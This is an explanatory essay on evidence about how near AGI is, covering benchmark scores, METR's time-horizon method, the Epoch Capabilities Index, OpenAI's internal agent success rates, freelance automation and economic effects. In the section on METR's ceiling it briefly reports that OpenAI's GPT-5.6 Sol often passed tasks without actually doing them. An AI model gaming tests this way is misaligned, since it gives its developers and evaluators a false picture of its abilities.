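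Invented numbers can illustrate how this evidence might change the chance that AGI is near. Suppose test scores had a 70% chance of beating most forecasts if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.75, which raises a 20% chance that AGI is near to 30%. Suppose also that, given the test scores, the leaders' predictions about work had an 80% chance of failing if AGI is near and a 95% chance if it isn't. That ratio is about 0.84, which lowers the 30% to 27%.

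The benchmark record gives more reason to doubt confident forecasts than late ones. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, but only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The 50% figure could easily still be reasonable after a few surprises about mathematics and code, but the 1% figure leaves almost no room for them. Now that a milestone forecast for 2054 has apparently been reached in 2026, people should be slow to call anything about AI 99% certain.

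## Test scores and the length of tasks on test suites

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but what that implies for AGI depends on what the tests measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. Researchers write or collect the tasks, decide what counts as a right answer, and usually have people attempt the tasks to check that they are possible. They then run a model on every task and report the share it gets right. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are too high to distinguish good models from better ones.

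A model may score higher than its predecessor because it is more capable, because its developer trained it on thousands of very similar tasks, because its training text included the answers, or because someone improved the harness that gives it tools and memory. Better reasoning should also help with work that nobody has tested the model on. Practice on similar tasks probably helps with some new work but not all, and memorised answers shouldn't help with any.

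Even a simple comparison of two models can mislead. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Depending on its results on those nine, Fable's average over the full set could fall anywhere in a 7.4-point range, which is larger than Astra's lead.

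### ARC-AGI

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

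ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in one puzzle. Early reasoning models scored about 3% on it, and the best score has since risen to about 95%. Models have become much better at finding a rule from a few examples. Some of the rise may come from practice, though, because developers know the format and can generate any number of training puzzles in it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, changed the format in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things out. People can complete all of the games, and a model scores well only if it doesn't need many more moves than they do. According to the foundation, the best model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and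 99.9% with another.

Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation prefers the 62.7% for comparing models, which makes sense because a better harness might have helped the others too. The 99.9% is more relevant to judging what AI can do when people set it up well, since an employer would also use the best software available. But a memory aid that is good enough for a game may not be good enough for a job that lasts months, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

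Scores on both tests rose quickly from near zero to high levels, as the commenter who replied to the forum sceptic had suggested they might. A near-zero score is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off. It may show only that the test is new and that models are just short of the ability it requires.

### FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level math problems with checkable answers. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, solving all but one of the problems, and it later solved the last one. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

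The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. These errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and correct answers to all of them were marked wrong, the model that scored 5% would have solved less than 9% of the sound problems.

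Leaked answers are harder to rule out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI said in January 2025 that the company had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on that material, but it makes a high score from an OpenAI model less convincing.

Audits of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, found more serious faults. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real program and a description of a bug in it. The model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

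A model that solved every task correctly could therefore score as little as 84%. To score higher, it would have to write its solutions in the specific way the tests require, which is easier if the tasks were in its training data. In its audit, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed". The faulty tests may also explain why the typical forecast for this benchmark in Epoch AI's survey was too high. The score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, close to the 84% level where those tests begin to affect results.

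The tests can also accept work that isn't good enough. In a follow-up study of the code changes that models submit on SWE-bench, METR found that the programs' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, according to a review of METR's research on the blog emptysqua.re. A change can fix the stated fault and still be hard to read or break something else.

The problem isn't limited to SWE-bench. thezvi notes that Epoch AI reviewed other benchmarks in November and found severe problems in some common ones.

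### Mathematics without an answer key

Unsolved problems avoid some of these faults, because no answer exists for a model to memorise. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Some of these solutions have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

The most reliable check uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A person or a model writes every step of the argument as code, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. This makes a logical error very unlikely, but someone still has to check that the theorem in the code matches the original problem.

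| Announced in 2026 | Claim | What has been checked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September, OpenAI | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | The Lean proof runs, but it doesn't match the written paper |
| 6 October, OpenAI | 722 manuscripts on open problems | Lean proofs for some, none for others |
| 26 October, OpenAI | Proof of the Kakeya conjecture and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI released the output for experts to study |
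| 26 October, OpenAI | Proof that Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI has kept the proof private while five physicists review it |
| 20 November, Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general form | Lean experts have certified the original hypothesis |

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Lean code with its paper and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution and that the paper describes something else. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

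The source of the ideas is also disputed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic who was working on the problem with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Parts of the answer to an open problem can leak before anyone publishes a solution.

Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* explains that the 722 manuscripts in the October release form 372 families, each with one main result, its consequences and sometimes a second proof. The release is therefore smaller than the number 722 suggests. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results for about 9% of them. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might be wrong. The 9% isn't comparable to a score on a school test, because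 people had tried and failed to solve each of these problems. Each published result took the equivalent of only about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

One of the October manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where a certain function equals zero and which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians knew that the important points lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann guessed in 1859 that they all lie on the line at 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none lie beyond 7/8, which was far better than any earlier result but still well short of proving the hypothesis.

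Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof in 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. This kind of comparison caused trouble for Navier–Stokes. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, but no one yet fully understands it.

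In his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose the proof's approach, which combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. Claude then went beyond what he could follow. The proof therefore shows what a leading expert can do with an AI model, but not what the model would have done without him.

Few people expected it so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had put the chance of AI solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research. Understanding AI suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and code. A model could then prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

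Both could be right. A computer can check a proof, and much programming work too, so a developer can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the successes. A wedding plan can't be checked this way, because the only real test is to hold the wedding. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence about milestones that consist mostly of checkable work, but weaker evidence about AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which has to beat professionals in every desk job. The results also meet only half of Hassabis's requirement for creativity, because people had made the conjectures that the models proved or disproved.

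### How METR measures the length of tasks

Long-term trends are hard to draw from ordinary benchmarks, because scores on each one approach the maximum and scores on its replacement start near zero. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed comparing tasks of very different difficulty by how long each takes a skilled person.

METR first needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set contained 66 single steps of software work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest contained research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then times people with the right expertise as they do the tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the longer tasks, which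 requires a programmer to match payments that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. It took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

Next, each model attempts the tasks, and software scores the results. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and usually fail at those that take days. METR fits a smooth curve to these results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

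P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when (t ÷ h)^b equals 1/4, so the same curve also gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values as of October 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, which implies that b is about 0.8. The curve then predicts that the model succeeds at 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 100-hour tasks. These hours measure how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish much faster.

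Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

### The series and its ceiling

The horizon has grown enormously. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Metavert's table continues the series, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

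| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

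METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It corrected a mistake in its method that March, and its current estimate for models released since 2023 is 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 129 days.

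The intervals are wide enough to leave the order of the models uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% success but shorter at 80%, and their intervals overlap in both columns. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Part of the trend may also come from the choice of unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models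 crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those years. This effect can't explain the growth since o1, because o1's horizon was already 40 minutes.

METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating also makes the estimates less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often found ways to pass a task without doing it. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

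In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

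METR is also testing a method that doesn't depend on ever longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it gave people eight hours to make a program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the level of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours. This was a small pilot on one task, but researchers can still use the method to compare models that are too capable for METR's suite to measure.

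### From a time horizon to a date

According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), people have used METR's chart to argue both that AGI is close and that disaster is close. To get a date from the chart, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that would amount to AGI, and she can't get that from METR's data. If she picks 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon has to double nearly seven times from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026. It would reach 2,000 hours in September 2028 if it doubled every 129 days, or in the spring of 2030 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

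The forecast also depends on the starting point. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, which alone could put the 2028 date anywhere from February 2028 to January 2029. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about ten and a half months, and assuming that AGI needs a horizon of ten years adds more than a year.

These dates can be dates for AGI only if success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it doesn't. He points out, as METR itself does, that software scores every task, that the model never has to deal with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. None of the models METR had tested at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they weren't typical.

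The human times may also be too long because METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the program they are working on. Naam notes that someone who knows the program well might finish up to ten times faster. If so, a 17-hour task on METR's scale could take the employee who would normally do it less than two hours. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents do even worse on the company's internal research, reaching 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

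These criticisms apply more to the length of the horizon than to its growth. If every estimate of how long a task takes people were ten times too high, the horizons would all be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. At 129 days per doubling, that error would delay any milestone by about 14 months. The delay would be longer if models improve more slowly at messy tasks, but METR's suite contains too few of them to tell.

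### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach to the problem of saturated tests. With its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it can compare models that took different benchmarks. The calculation gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts them all until they fit the published scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

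The number s sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If one model took an old benchmark and a medium one, and another took the medium one and a new one, the medium benchmark links all three. Examiners compare pupils who sat different papers in a similar way. The scale is arbitrary, so zero has no meaning and a score of 150 isn't twice 75.

On the index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models in the title led the index by November, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

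Epoch AI estimates that scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the pace has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Neither figure suggests that progress has slowed.

The ECI and METR's horizon agree well. Naam relays a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's estimate. But the agreement is partly circular, because the rule comes from the models that METR had tested. It is also weak evidence that these models are close to AGI, since both measures are based largely on tasks that software can score.

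### Scoring AGI as a whole

The ECI has no point at which a model counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to supply one. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mind. To measure this, they borrow from a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human intelligence tests. It leads them to ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100:

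| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The total score doesn't show this unevenness. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. For example, it would have to learn about its employer again every day.

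The score rose from 27 to 57 in about two and a half years. Most of the gain came from abilities that were already improving, so it would be a mistake to draw a straight line through the two points and expect 100 in early 2029. The score for memory storage stayed at zero, and it will probably stay there as long as developers keep a model's settings fixed after training. Long inputs and searchable notes can hide the problem, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat these as workarounds.

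The scale also doesn't measure abilities far above the human level. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis gets the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5. That is reasonable if AGI means an artificial mind like an educated adult's. But the scale leaves out the most important change of 2026 for someone who wants to know when AI will transform research.

### What the tests leave out

Employers often give people goals that are vague or that change along the way, and Lee points out that colleagues may disagree about whether someone has done the work well. METR's November update included a task of this kind, which was to design new tests for AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so weakness at it is relevant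 to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as well as to broader definitions of AGI.

Tests also rarely measure learning on the job. A model starts each task with no memory of the last one, and the task contains everything it needs to know. A new employee may be slow in the first week and very good after a year, because she has learned which customers complain and which parts of the software break. A test of this kind of learning would have to last for months, with later tasks that depend on earlier ones. It would be expensive, and the model would be out of date before the results came in.

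Most of these measures also leave out physical work. METR looked at nine benchmarks in other fields, including robotics and self-driving cars, and found that the length of tasks was generally growing at rates similar to the seven-month doubling in its original study. But a robot that improves at the same rate as a coding agent can remain years behind it if it started from a lower level. That lag matters a great deal for AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which includes every task that people do, but not for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers only work that isn't primarily physical.

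## AI at work in companies and the economy

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents finish the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. Until then, outsiders could only guess how well high test scores carry over to real work. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, compares these figures with estimates based on tests. At OpenAI, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent task length is about nine minutes. The test-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

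The nine-hour and six-hour figures come from the rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into 80% time horizons, not from METR's measurements. If the rule makes the newest models' time horizons twice as long as they should be, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 17-fold, which is still very large.

### How OpenAI measured its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, explains that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could bias the success rate in either direction. In OpenAI's first report, a task could count as a success even if a human had helped, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

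On 18 November OpenAI published an update under the same main title, which gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are compatible with a horizon of 16 minutes because that horizon requires 80% success, which is a strict standard. A rough fit of METR's curve to the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, and the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The 16-minute estimate matches Naam's partly by luck, because he also adjusts for unclear requests and faulty tools. The fit uses only two rates per month and extends the curve far below two hours, so the exact values don't mean much.

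On this fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 50% growth rate is not much slower than the one METR finds on its tests, where the horizon doubles every 129 days. Naam's claim that real-world ability is growing dramatically more slowly than forecast applies to the 80% horizon and doesn't necessarily hold for the 50% horizon.

Google's figures can't settle the question of growth because, according to Naam, the similar chart the company published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model covers only one period.

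### Explanations for the gap

Part of the gap arises because METR mostly times people who are new to a program, and they work more slowly than people who know it well. If the difference in speed is as much as tenfold, the remaining gap is about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Adjusting for this difference would change what an hour on METR's scale means, but not how capable the models are.

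Vague requests also shorten a model's time horizon, and they shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours on clear tasks. Suppose 15% of the requests it gets at work are impossible because the researcher left out something essential or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, its 80% horizon would fall to 33 minutes and its 50% horizon to about 11 hours.

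Naam's 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment for such requests, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But the example shows how sensitive the 80% figure is to the size of the adjustment. It also suggests why the 80% figure might barely change as models improve, since a better model can do longer tasks but still can't do impossible ones.

According to OpenAI's September report, researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If the four-hour tasks of October were harder than those of March, the success rates understate how much the models improved. The rates could also overstate the improvement, since researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and may stop giving them the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation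 may account for part of the gain.

Finally, some of the gap is probably a real lack of ability. Success depends heavily on the kind of work, as these figures from OpenAI and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* show:

| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
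| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, and the tasks may differ in length. Even so, the lowest rate is for writing code, which is surprising because models do so well on coding tests. TechRadar also reports that agents struggle with planning experiments and with research judgement, and that work which looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. This fits METR's finding that models do worse at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, although OpenAI's figures suggest that models also struggle with some coding.

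Slow adoption is an unlikely explanation for these results, because OpenAI's researchers use agents all day and have access to models that the company hasn't released. An accounting firm, by contrast, might get little from AI because its staff don't know how to use it.

### The case for trusting the test trend

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who argues that METR's horizon, the ECI and a set of machine-learning research tasks all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending these trends "suggests very short timelines". Exponential growth would soon close even a large gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 21 months at METR's pace. Naam similarly notes that a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings.

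He answers that work isn't following the tests' growth rate. A 33-fold increase in the 80% horizon at OpenAI would take nearly eight years at the slow rate the rough fit suggests, but about two years at the 50% horizon's rate. The disagreement therefore depends more on which rate will continue than on the size of today's gap, and seven months of data from one company aren't enough to determine which rate that will be.

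Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers METR's time horizon to any other single benchmark because its tasks resemble the work needed to improve AI, though he accepts that they are better defined than much of what researchers do. If the trends merely continue, he expects something like AGI in three to four years. He also reports a common argument that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter replied that being able to build a major feature in a few weeks doesn't qualify a junior programmer to lead a huge project for years. The reply is fair, because longer projects require different decisions as well as more of the same work.

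Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that companies have unreleased models that are better than public ones, so outsiders who look only at released models may miss an acceleration. This is a good reason to distrust public scores as a measure of the latest progress, but it doesn't explain the low success rates at OpenAI, where researchers already use such models.

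### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on work that clients have paid for. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 per project.

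An agent completes each project from start to finish, and human judges compare its work with a paid professional's. The main result is the "automation rate", the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept. Some clients would accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price, so agents' share of the market could exceed the automation rate.

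When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, but the best agent still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six.

Claude Mythos Preview's curve from METR's tests predicts success on about 43% of tasks that take a person 25 hours, far more than the 16.1% that Fable 5 achieved on the RLI. The comparison is rough because the models are different and most of the RLI's fields have little to do with software, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from messy work. But it makes it less likely that the gap Naam found comes from some peculiarity of OpenAI's data.

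Even a very high rate would not mean that agents could replace freelancers altogether. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the RLI's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already found the client, agreed on what the client wants and collected the necessary files. These steps can be a large part of a freelancer's job.

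### What companies pay for AI

An agent that fails at more than half of its tasks can still save time. Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours, an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, and the programmer needs 30 minutes to write the request and check the result. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends an average of 30 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or about 127 minutes, which saves her almost an hour. But if writing and checking take 100 minutes, the average rises to 197 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

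OpenAI's researchers evidently think their agents are valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, at list prices that the researchers don't pay. A survey asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than a real purchase.

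Companies outside OpenAI are buying AI products. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, and Todd warns that its growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

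The most recent revenue figures are less certain than the trend. Most are annualised, meaning that they are full-year estimates made by multiplying revenue from a recent month or quarter. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In mid-August 2026 one report put it at more than $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion. A rise that large in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an August Reuters report that relied on a single unnamed source.

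High revenue shows that customers expect AI to be useful, and continued growth suggests that many of them are satisfied. Neither shows how close the product is to AGI, since businesses also spend heavily on products such as cloud storage that nobody expects to become a general intelligence.

### Adoption, profits and jobs

People have taken up AI faster than companies have changed how they work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It estimates the yearly US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they actually pay, so a free chatbot can produce a lot of it without adding much to GDP.

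American companies are adopting AI more slowly. In a Census Bureau survey, the share that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would reach half in nearly five years. Each company counts equally, whether it is a bakery or a bank, so the share is a poor measure of how much of the economy's work involves AI.

The consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows a similar contrast among larger companies. The share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings from AI stayed at 37%. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company that gained 1% last year and 5% this year counts the same both times. It does show that, on the whole, companies that had seen no benefit weren't starting to see one.

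The evidence on employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Such an effect might appear first in software and customer service, where beginners often get the simple, well-defined tasks that agents do best. The cause is disputed, because technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and beginners tend to suffer first when hiring slows. A gap that kept growing long after those shocks, and across many industries, would be harder to explain without AI.

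Companies' own statements are a weaker source. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 American job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Some companies may not disclose that they replaced people with AI, and others may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors would rather hear about automation than falling sales. Even at face value, the six-month total is small, since American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month.

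### Slow spread or a delayed jump

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives reasons to expect this combination of fast progress on tests and modest economic effects. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy. Spread depends on how quickly people learn new skills, organisations change their routines and lawmakers adapt the rules. The essay's best-known precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. On this view, AI will also take decades to transform the economy, however well models score on tests.

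Kapoor also doubts that test results carry over easily to less defined work. When METR found in November that models do poorly on open-ended tasks, he said he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America.

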